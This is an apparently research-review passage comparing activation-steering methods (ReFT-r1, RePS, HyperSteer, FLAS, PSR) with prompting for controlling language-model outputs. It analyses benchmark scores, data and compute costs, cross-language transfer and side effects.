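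A search over prompts could also lose some of its advantage to noise, as the search over factors does, because five answers are too few to choose reliably between similar prompts. But even one improved template, used for every concept, would make the comparison fairer without any search.

### Answer length

The 128-token limit on Gemma-2 cuts off many answers. When Wu and colleagues gradually raised the limit for prompted models from both Gemma families, the scores of almost all the models kept rising. The average score peaked at 768 tokens, which they adopted as the limit for Gemma-3. They kept the 128-token limit for Gemma-2 so that their results would stay comparable with AxBench.

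The short limit therefore hurts prompting. It may also make the gap look too small, but that depends on how much steered answers would improve with a longer limit, and Wu and colleagues varied the length only for prompting. A vector acts from the first word, so the concept tends to appear early, while a prompted model may answer the question first and bring in the concept later. An early cut-off would then hurt prompting more than steering. A longer answer also gives a steered model more chances to repeat itself or become incoherent.

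The judge appears to give longer answers higher scores, which complicates the comparison. Leaving the end-of-answer marker out of training raised the steering scores, but it also teaches a model to keep writing. With a limit of 128 tokens, many answers reach the limit anyway, so the extra length adds little to the scores. With a limit of 768 tokens, it could add more, which would favour trained vectors over a prompted model that stops when it has finished.

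### Training and testing on different requests

Wu and colleagues found that steering scores differed considerably between text, code and mathematics. They attribute the difference to training vectors for code and mathematics concepts on one kind of request and testing them on another. Some of the difference may have another cause, since any method would find it hard to work a concept such as an integral sign into an answer on an unrelated topic. Prompting has no training data, so this mismatch can't affect it, and comparing its scores across the three groups would help to separate the two causes.

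If the mismatch is the cause, the gap looks larger than it is, and the share closed could be considerably higher. About 30% of AxBench's instructions concern code or mathematics. If 30% of the concepts do too, and trained vectors score half as well on those as on the rest, removing that penalty would raise ReFT-r1 from 0.630 to 0.741 and RePS from 0.892 to 1.049, and RePS would have closed 92% of the gap. The penalty of one half is invented, but the example shows that a problem with a minority of the concepts could account for most of the remaining gap.

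The Gemma-3 results suggest a smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained the Gemma-3 vectors on general requests for every concept, and the RePS vector still reached only 82% to 83% of prompting's score, the same as at layer 20 of the Gemma-2 models. However, they also raised the length limit to the value that suited prompting best. The two changes have opposite effects and may have cancelled out.

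### Shares from an independent test

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* avoids several of these problems because it tested prompting and the steering methods under the same conditions. It reports each method's gain over the unsteered model's score. These gains can be used directly in the formula, because subtracting the same starting score from every method's score doesn't change the share of the gap closed.

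| Method | Share of ReFT-r1's gap closed, Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| RePS | 47% | 67% |
| FLAS | 42% | 62% |
| HyperSteer | 34% | 75% |

RePS's shares are close to the 44% and 59% from the published layer 20 scores, even though this test used one steering strength per method rather than one per concept. With only 50 concepts, each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. The hypernetworks fall well short of prompting, probably in part because they were trained on only 500 concepts.

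In two separate sets of measurements on the 9B model, the RePS vector closed about three fifths to two thirds of the gap between ReFT-r1 and an untuned prompt.

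## What each method costs in data, tuning and computation

Prompting takes the fewest resources for any number of concepts, because it needs only one written instruction per concept and no training. Most of the resources spent on steering vectors go into finding good training settings and steering factors, and very little goes into training data. HyperSteer's large network starts to save computation once a developer has several hundred concepts.

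The budgets below are for one concept, 500 concepts (the size of an AxBench dataset) and 16,000 concepts (about as many as one SAE supplies).

### Training data

Stanford NLP put the price of a training example written by GPT-4o-mini at less than $0.00006. ReFT-r1 uses 144 examples per concept, so its data cost at most

144 × $0.00006 = $0.00864

The table applies the same price to the other methods.

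| Method | Data needed | 1 concept | 500 concepts | 16,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1 written prompt per concept | $0.0001 | $0.05 | $1.70 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 examples per concept | $0.009 | $4.30 | $138 |
| RePS | 72 answer pairs per concept | $0.004 | $2.20 | $69 |
| HyperSteer, full training set | 1,152,000 examples in total | $69 | $69 | $69 |
| SAE feature chosen by output score | No examples, but a trained SAE | $0 | $0 | $0 |

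The prompting row is a rough estimate. It assumes a 100-token request and a 150-token finished prompt, at GPT-4o-mini's prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

The cost in the ReFT-r1 row is probably too high, because GPT-4o-mini writes only half of the examples. The model being steered writes the other half, which all concepts share. Counting only GPT-4o-mini's answers would halve the cost and make it equal to that of RePS, whose ordinary answers also seem to come from the model being steered. But $0.00006 buys only 100 tokens of output, so longer answers would cost somewhat more than the table shows.

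Many of the 144 examples may also be unnecessary. Stanford NLP trained ReFT-r1 on ten concepts with 6 to 144 examples each, and its scores levelled off beyond a certain number of examples.

A developer who uses the finished HyperSteer network pays for no further examples.

The zero in the last row does not include the data and computation needed to produce the SAE itself. Arad and colleagues could use the ready-made Gemma Scope SAEs, but a developer with another model might have to train an SAE and label its features first. Even for Gemma, the instruction-tuned 2B model had no SAEs of its own, so Stanford NLP steered it with SAEs trained on the base version.

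### Choosing a steering factor

AxBench's 14 factors and ten instructions add up quickly:

14 × 10 = 140 answers per concept

140 × 500 = 70,000 answers

140 × 16,000 = 2,240,000 answers

A developer who only wants a working factor needs half of these answers, because the other half is used only for scoring. Prompting needs none of them, though a developer who wanted to compare several prompts would have to run a similar test.

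Each answer receives three ratings, so a full test of one concept takes 420 ratings. If each rating is a separate request in which GPT-4o-mini reads 400 tokens and writes 50, one rating would cost $0.00009 and 420 would cost about 4 cents, more than four times as much as ReFT-r1's training data. At that rate, testing 500 concepts would cost $19, and testing 16,000 would cost about $600.

Wu and colleagues report that generating the answers takes less than five minutes with a limit of 128 tokens per answer and five to ten minutes with a limit of 768. Training a RePS vector takes five to eight minutes, so on Gemma-3 the search for a steering factor can take longer than the training.

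Vectors with a learned factor avoid this search, but in the published tests of HyperSteer, Sun and colleagues still picked the factor with the best score.

Arad and colleagues' procedure uses word counts and perplexity, so it needs no judge. It requires 600 short texts per feature, which take computing time but incur no fees.

### Searching for training settings

In Wu and colleagues' search for training settings, the grid for a plain vector combined two batch sizes, two learning rates, three training lengths and two dropout rates, which makes 24 settings. They tried these at three layers of each Gemma-2 model and seven layers of each Gemma-3 model:

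24 × 3 = 72 runs

24 × 7 = 168 runs

The RePS paper reports about 1,000 tuning runs in total. This probably covers only RePS, because the rival objectives were also tuned, and nine combinations of objective and edit, at 72 runs per combination on each of two Gemma-2 models, would already make 1,296 runs.

Each run trains one vector for each of the three development concepts, so a search trains 216 vectors on one Gemma-2 model and 504 on one Gemma-3 model. At five to eight minutes per vector, training alone would take 18 to 29 GPU hours for the Gemma-2 model and 42 to 67 for the Gemma-3 model. These estimates are high because the grid includes shorter runs.

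How much this matters depends on how many concepts share the result. The table is for a plain RePS vector on one Gemma-2 model.

| Concepts wanted | Vectors trained in the search | Vectors trained in total | Share spent on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 217 | 99.5% |
| 500 | 216 | 716 | 30% |
| 16,000 | 216 | 16,216 | 1.3% |

Anyone steering the same Gemma models can reuse the published settings and skip the search. On a model without published settings, a developer who wants to steer a single concept would spend nearly all of the budget searching for training settings, while a written prompt would take a few seconds to try.

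### Computation for training

Papers on steering report computation in different units, so their figures are hard to compare directly. Sun and colleagues count TFLOPs (here, trillions of arithmetic operations) and find that one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666. Wu and colleagues give the training time for RePS in minutes.

| Method | 1 concept | 500 concepts | 16,000 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 666 TFLOPs | 333,000 TFLOPs | 10.7 million TFLOPs |
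| RePS | 5–8 minutes | 42–67 hours | 56–89 days |
| Output score | 0.03 TFLOPs | 13 TFLOPs | 416 TFLOPs |

The RePS times are for one GPU processing the concepts one at a time. Wu and colleagues split the concepts among several GPUs, which shortens the elapsed time but not the total GPU time.

RePS needs more computation than the language-modelling objective for two reasons. It usually trained for longer, and every pair passes through the model four times, because each half of the loss needs the probabilities of both answers. On Gemma-2-2B, the chosen settings give

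Language modelling: 6 passes × 72 answers = 432

RePS: 18 passes × 72 pairs × 4 = 5,184

RePS processes 12 times as many answers as the language-modelling vector on the 2B model, and 6 times as many on the 9B model, where the language-modelling vector trained for 12 passes. Dropping the negative half of the loss, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* does, would halve the number of answers RePS processes.

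The output score is by far the cheapest to compute. It requires one run of the model per feature, on a prompt of about five tokens. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, so one run takes

2 × 2.6 billion × 5 = 26 billion operations

or about 0.03 TFLOPs. Scoring 16,000 features would take less computation than training one ReFT-r1 vector. But a developer also has to budget for another method to cover the concepts whose features the filter rejects.

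### When HyperSteer becomes cheaper than ReFT-r1

Training HyperSteer takes a lot of resources. With cross-attention, its network has almost as many parameters (0.998 times) as Gemma-2-2B, the model it steers. A ReFT-r1 vector for that model has 2,304 trainable numbers, about a millionth as many.

The investment is shared among all the concepts in training. Sun and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 16,000 concepts and measured how much computation each needed per concept to match ReFT-r1's loss. They fitted a curve to the results, where c is the number of training concepts:

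TFLOPs per concept = 87.7 + 1521 · exp(−0.0034c)

Setting this equal to ReFT-r1's 666 gives the break-even point:

exp(−0.0034c) = (666.3 − 87.7) / 1521 = 0.380

c = −ln(0.380) / 0.0034 ≈ 284

ReFT-r1's own cost has an uncertainty of about 21 TFLOPs, which moves the break-even point to anywhere between 274 and 295 concepts.

| Training concepts | HyperSteer, TFLOPs per concept | HyperSteer, total | ReFT-r1, total |
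|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,558 | 15,600 | 6,700 |
| 100 | 1,170 | 117,000 | 66,600 |
| 284 | 667 | 189,000 | 189,000 |
| 500 | 366 | 183,000 | 333,000 |
| 1,000 | 138 | 138,000 | 666,000 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 1.4 million | 10.7 million |

The curve doesn't extend to a single concept, but nobody would train a network of this size for one.

With 16,000 concepts, HyperSteer takes about an eighth of ReFT-r1's computation. Oddly, the fitted curve implies that training on 1,000 concepts takes less total computation than training on 500. This could happen if more varied data helped the network reach the target in fewer steps, but it may also be a flaw in the fitted formula. The break-even point lies in the same steep part of the curve, so "a few hundred concepts" is a safer estimate than 284.

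The comparison also depends on what counts as matching ReFT-r1. Sun and colleagues stopped training HyperSteer when it reached ReFT-r1's average loss on ten concepts. All ten were in HyperSteer's training set, so the result doesn't show how much training HyperSteer needs before it can handle new descriptions. Matching ReFT-r1's loss also doesn't guarantee matching its steering score, because two methods with the same loss on example answers can differ in how well the model writes its own.

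The HyperSteer networks with published steering scores probably needed more computation than the curve suggests, because they trained for three full passes through the data. If an example has about 200 tokens, Gemma-2-2B needs about 1 TFLOP to read it, and the rest of the training step might bring this to 1.5. Three passes through 72 examples would then take

3 × 72 × 1.5 = 324 TFLOPs per concept

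That is about half the computation ReFT-r1 needs, instead of an eighth. It also doesn't change with the number of concepts in the training set, because a fixed number of passes means the same number of examples per concept. The curve therefore falls only if training stops early.

Training HyperSteer on all 16,000 concepts may not save any computation for a developer who needs far fewer. The 1.4 million TFLOPs on the curve would be enough to train about 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors, and the rough estimate for three full passes would be enough for about 7,800. HyperSteer is more attractive when users keep asking for new concepts, because each one then needs a run of the network instead of another 666 TFLOPs of training.

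### Costs while the model runs

A steering vector adds almost no computation to running a model. On Gemma-2-2B, it takes 2,304 additions per token, while the model itself takes about 5.2 billion operations. Steering vectors also need little storage. At two bytes per number, 16,000 of them take up about 74 megabytes.

A written instruction costs more because the model has to read it. For an instruction of 100 tokens, this takes

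100 × 5.2 billion = 0.52 TFLOPs

The model also has to keep the instruction's keys and values in memory while it writes the answer, which takes about 11 megabytes on Gemma-2-2B. If many requests begin with the same instruction, a server can compute the keys and values once and reuse them. Each request then takes much less computation, though every new token still has to attend to the instruction.

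HyperSteer's cross-attention version has to run for every request because its vector depends on the user's prompt. The network reads only the short description token by token, so a 15-token description takes about 0.08 TFLOPs, less than reading the instruction. Memory is the larger burden, because the network takes up about 5.2 gigabytes, as much as the 2B model, and has to stay loaded. The network also delays the first word of the answer, because it needs the main model's activations at layer 20 to produce a vector, and the later layers can't run until that vector is ready.

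The description-only version avoids these costs. A developer can generate a vector for each concept once, store the vectors and unload the network.

FLAS requires the most computation while generating an answer because its network takes three steps for every token. If the network's single layer is about as large as one of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, these steps add roughly 12% to the computation.

Wu and colleagues point out that merging LoRA adapters into the model's weights is impractical when different users need different adapters, and that swapping adapters during generation slows the model. Steering vectors are easier to mix because a server can add a different vector for each user while processing their requests together. The LoReFT edits in the RePS experiments act only on the first five and last five tokens of the prompt, so they add no computation during generation.

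These figures are estimates based on model and vector sizes, and the methods could rank differently by actual delay. When a model generates one token at a time, loading its weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, and software that intervenes on activations can add further delay. Wu and colleagues describe the overhead of a steering vector as small but don't report a measured time. A useful test would run prompting, a fixed vector and HyperSteer on the same server and record the time to the first word, generation speed and memory use.

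### Access to the model

All the steering methods require access to the model's activations while it runs. Training a ReFT-r1 or RePS vector also requires gradients, which pass back through every layer above the edit. HyperSteer's cross-attention version has to read activations for each request as well as change them. Computing the output score requires an edit and the model's next-token probabilities.

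A developer can meet these requirements by running an open-weight model. A commercial service that only accepts and returns text rules out steering, however little data, tuning or computation the method needs, unless the provider adds steering as a feature. Prompting works with both, and Sun and colleagues list the need for internal access as a limitation that prompting doesn't share.

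## Whether the gains carry over to other models, concepts and tests

Most of the published gains come from Gemma models answering short English requests, with concepts taken from SAE labels. In tests by other research groups, RePS generally improves on ReFT-r1, but prompting still beats both. RePS does about as well as a plain prompt when the aim is broad, such as an enthusiastic tone. It does much worse when the answer must contain an exact phrase, and its scores drop when the user writes in another language.

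These tests cover the methods unevenly. Two groups compared RePS with prompting on Llama or Qwen models. None of the tests included HyperSteer on models other than Gemma-2 or on concepts absent from its training, and none compared output-score selection with prompting.

### AxBench with new training data

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* kept AxBench's Gemma-2 models, concepts and judge but replaced the training data. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from a different company, wrote the answer pairs and steering prompts, so GPT-4o-mini no longer judged methods trained on its own writing. RePS still closed 47% of ReFT-r1's gap on the 2B model and 67% on the 9B, slightly more than in the published results, which suggests that the judge's bias toward its own style did not produce much of RePS's progress. RePS trained for the same 216 steps as in the original work, so a training length chosen on three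 concepts also worked with new text.

The separate ratings show where the remaining gap comes from. The table gives the change from the unsteered 9B model, averaged over 50 concepts.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss in instruction rating | Loss in fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| RePS | 1.387 | 0.663 | 0.142 |
| HyperSteer | 1.246 | 0.442 | 0.092 |
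| ReFT-r1 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |

All three steering methods brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but they scored lower overall because their answers strayed from the user's request. Weaker steering would keep the answers closer to the request, but the researchers had already picked the strength with the best overall score for each method.

PSR (prompt steering replacement), the method from *Steer Like the LLM* that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations, again outperformed prompting. Its all-layer version raised the overall score by about 0.10 points more than prompting did on the 2B model and 0.15 more on the 9B. This supports the original claim, although the test used the same two models and layer 20 concept lists.

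SAE features chosen by their labels gained less than 0.08 points on either model, and features chosen by labelled text gained even less. The weakness of ordinary SAE steering therefore doesn't depend on AxBench's training data.

The rerun also included a cruder prompt that wasn't adapted to each concept, a fixed sentence telling the model to answer with content related to the concept. It gained 0.601 points on the 2B model, slightly less than RePS's 0.633, but 0.985 on the 9B model, well above RePS's 0.879.

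With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, RePS gained 0.202 points on the 2B model and 0.583 on the 9B. HyperSteer did better, at 0.251 and 0.714, perhaps because its network can share what it learns between concepts. The procedure may explain part of the drop for RePS. If the number of passes through the data stayed the same, RePS trained for 36 steps instead of 216, but the researchers still used the steering factor they had chosen for the fully trained vector.

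### Requests in other languages

The same paper tested the English-trained methods on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It used 20 requests for each of 50 concepts, translated into each language. The table shows the gain in overall score over an unsteered model answering in the same language.

| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
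| Prompting | 0.844 | 0.846 | 1.028 | 0.978 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.947 | 0.867 | 1.180 | 1.134 |
| LoReFT | 0.877 | 0.694 | 0.917 | 0.730 |
| RePS | 0.633 | 0.363 | 0.879 | 0.672 |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.335 | 0.913 | 0.698 |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.262 | 0.854 | 0.597 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.449 | 0.295 | 0.576 | 0.351 |

Prompting lost almost nothing, while RePS and HyperSteer each lost about 43% of their gain on the 2B model and 24% on the 9B model. In these languages, RePS closed only 12% of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting on the 2B model and 51% on the 9B model.

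The gain in the concept rating carried over well to other languages. On the 2B model, RePS raised this rating by 0.919 points in English and 0.893 in the other languages. But it lowered the instruction rating by 0.479 points in English and 0.820 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.169 and 0.429. The vectors were trained only on English answers, so they may push the model towards English words in the middle of, say, a Korean sentence. Counting how often the steered answers switch language would test this explanation. A prompted model also gets its instruction in English, but it can apply it in whatever language the user writes.

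### Broad aims and exact wording

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RePS on behaviours that people might want to control. Their benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the first level might be enthusiasm, the second enthusiasm expressed through celebratory emphasis, and the third use of the word "hooray".

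Each level has eight concepts per domain, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions for each concept. Each question has two answers that differ as little as possible except in the concept. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rates concept, instruction-following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the score is again their harmonic mean. The averages below come from the paper's results table and weight the three domains equally.

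| Level and model | DiffMean | RePS | Plain prompt | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Broad aim* | | | | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.00 | 3.02 | 2.96 | 3.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.69 | 2.79 | 2.75 | 3.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.68 | 2.87 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| *Manner of expression* | | | | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.84 | 3.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.83 | 2.78 | 3.12 | 3.50 |
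| *Exact wording* | | | | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.09 | 1.92 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.14 | 1.01 | 3.11 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 1.00 | 2.72 | 3.21 |

For broad aims, RePS and a plain prompt are roughly tied on all three models. RePS beats the plain prompt on the personality concepts at the second level, for example by 3.16 to 2.70 on Qwen. Adding three example pairs to the prompt puts prompting ahead again on Qwen and Llama, even on those concepts. A slightly more careful prompt can therefore widen the gap between prompting and RePS.

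The collapse at the third level is surprising, since making a particular word more likely seems easy for a vector. The training data may partly explain this. The two answers in a pair share most of their words, and RePS averages log-probabilities over the whole answer. If the required phrase is two tokens out of 100, only 2% of that average directly measures whether the model produces it. Timing is another difficulty, because a fixed vector pushes towards the phrase at every token, while a prompted model can produce it where it fits.

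DiffMean nearly matches RePS at the first two levels, although on AxBench it scored only about a third as much as RePS at layer 20 of the same Gemma model. Cleaner training pairs can't fully explain the difference, because *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also gave DiffMean two answers to each instruction, and DiffMean still gained only 0.346 points on the 9B model, compared with 0.879 for RePS. The questions probably matter too, since Xu and colleagues wrote them for each concept's subject area, and the unsteered Gemma model already scored 1.19 out of 4 for broad aims. Strengthening a tendency that already fits the question should be easier than working apple trees into advice on an unrelated subject.

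### Other layers and model families

RePS also trails prompting on Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model. In the tests for *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, it reached 89% of prompting's score on that model, compared with 83% at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Those tests still used concepts like those in AxBench.

The evidence for hypernetworks on other model families comes from their developers. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS for layer 20 of Qwen3-4B and report a held-out score of 0.960, slightly below its score on Gemma-2-2B. This shows that the method can work outside Gemma, but no independent group has tested whether it beats prompting there.

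Layer choice matters a lot for single vectors, and it remains a problem on each new model. No simple rule gives the best layer for FLAS either. On Gemma-2-2B, it scored 1.044 at layer 10, 0.946 at layer 15 and 1.015 at layer 20. Copying a layer's relative depth from one model to another is therefore only a starting point.

### Personas and formatting

*Steer Like the LLM* compares prompting with a plain vector that the paper describes as closely resembling ReFT-r1. The vector uses the language-modelling objective but lacks ReFT-r1's detection mechanism. The vector and ReFT-r1 score within 0.005 points of each other on AxBench, so the vector is a reasonable stand-in, though its results don't test ReFT-r1 directly.

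In the persona test, the researchers steered models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. They adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then rated how strongly the answers showed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | PSR at all layers | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.9 | 85.6 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
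| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 85.9 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

On the Llama models, the single-layer vector scores about half as high as prompting. Training vectors for all layers with the same objective closes most of that gap, and on Qwen it puts steering slightly ahead of prompting. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from limiting the edit to one layer. The averages cover only three traits, so PSR's small leads on the Llama models are weak evidence of a real difference.

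A second test asked for formats such as a set number of sections. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the format.

| Model | No steering | Vector at one layer | Prompting | Prompting and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 11.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 19.0 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 13.4 | 85.7 | 91.5 |

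The vector did almost nothing by itself on three of the four models. The test put the vector at a disadvantage, because the researchers fixed its factor at 1 and five of the twelve formats depend on details, such as the number of sections, that a single vector can't express. Adding the same kind of vector to a prompted model still improved accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, while coherence fell by 0.5 to 4.2 points on a scale of 100. A developer with access to the activations can therefore combine prompting and steering, and a vector too weak to be useful alone may still make a prompt more reliable.

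### Truthfulness and emotion

On some behaviours, even simple vectors beat a written instruction. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces a vector that needs no training and tests it on truthfulness, the Big Five personality traits, basic emotions and AxBench. The method starts with the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, then keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the others:

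v = P(μ − μ̄)

Here μ is the concept's average, μ̄ is the average over all concepts and P is the projection onto the directions the method keeps. The method aims to remove accidental differences in topic or style from the vector. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the other tests from 0 to 100.

| Method | Truthfulness | Personality | Emotion | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
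| No steering | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 0.17 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 1.03 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 0.48 |
| Projected vector | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 0.84 |

Prompting leads by a wide margin on AxBench but comes last among the three steering methods on everything else. It even lowers the truthfulness score, which is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones. The prompt may explain these poor results. The paper's example tells the model to focus on "incorporating" the concept throughout its responses, which suits a topic like weddings but is an odd way to ask for true answers. The researchers also tuned the vectors' settings for each concept but don't describe a similar search for prompts.

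The test shows that AxBench's ranking of prompting and steering needn't hold for other kinds of behaviour. It didn't include ReFT-r1, RePS, HyperSteer or output-score selection, so it isn't evidence that any of them would beat prompting on these behaviours.

### General ability and safety

The arithmetic losses in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* showed that a good AxBench score can hide serious damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* measures eleven side effects. Besides AxBench's instruction and fluency ratings, they cover general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each, the researchers compute

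loss = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the scale

and reverse the sign for measures where lower is better. A drop in fluency from 2.0 to 1.8 and a drop in knowledge from 70% to 60% both count as 0.1. The composite is the plain average of the eleven losses.

No activation method, at any strength tested, had both a higher concept rating and a smaller composite loss than prompting. All-layer PSR, which had the best overall score among them, had composite losses of 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B. The researchers then drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. When all weightings were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws on each model there was still no activation method that beat prompting on both rating and loss. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this was true of 89% of draws on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B.

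"Unbeaten" is a modest standard, because a method that expresses the concept more strongly than prompting meets it even if its side effects are worse. Steering does express the concept more strongly here, but with more side effects, which some developers might accept. A serious failure can also barely change the average. If a model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 93% to 9% and nothing else changed, the composite loss would be only 0.84 / 11 ≈ 0.08.

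As a side effect, weak steering sometimes improved the 2B model's answers to the knowledge questions. Reversing the vector removed the improvement or made the answers worse than they were without steering, which suggests that the vector's direction mattered, and not just the disturbance to the model.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) also measures general ability alongside behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It compares four older steering methods, so it provides no evidence about those developed to match prompting.

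### Long conversations and several concepts

In a conversation, the model rereads its own steered text at every turn. The vector then acts on a context that already contains the concept, so a steering factor that suits a single answer could become too strong after a few turns. In a 20-turn test, the projected vector from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* kept a combined concept and fluency score of about 80% and eventually matched a system prompt, while the other steering methods drifted. The test did not include ReFT-r1, RePS or HyperSteer, and we can't tell from their results on single answers how they would behave after 20 turns.

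There is a similar lack of evidence on combining concepts. AxBench, SteerEval and the rerun with new data all steer towards one concept at a time. Adding two vectors is easy:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

But if the vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, the push along v₁ is α₁ + cα₂ instead of α₁. With both factors at 10 and a similarity of 0.5, each concept receives a push of 15, so factors that worked separately may be too strong together. Trying every pair of AxBench's 14 factors would mean testing 196 combinations, while a prompt would need only another sentence. *Steer Like the LLM* cites a 2025 method by Nguyen and colleagues for steering towards several attributes, which uses a gate to set the strength at each token. Wu and colleagues gained almost nothing from such gates with a single concept, but they could be more useful when two vectors interfere with each other.
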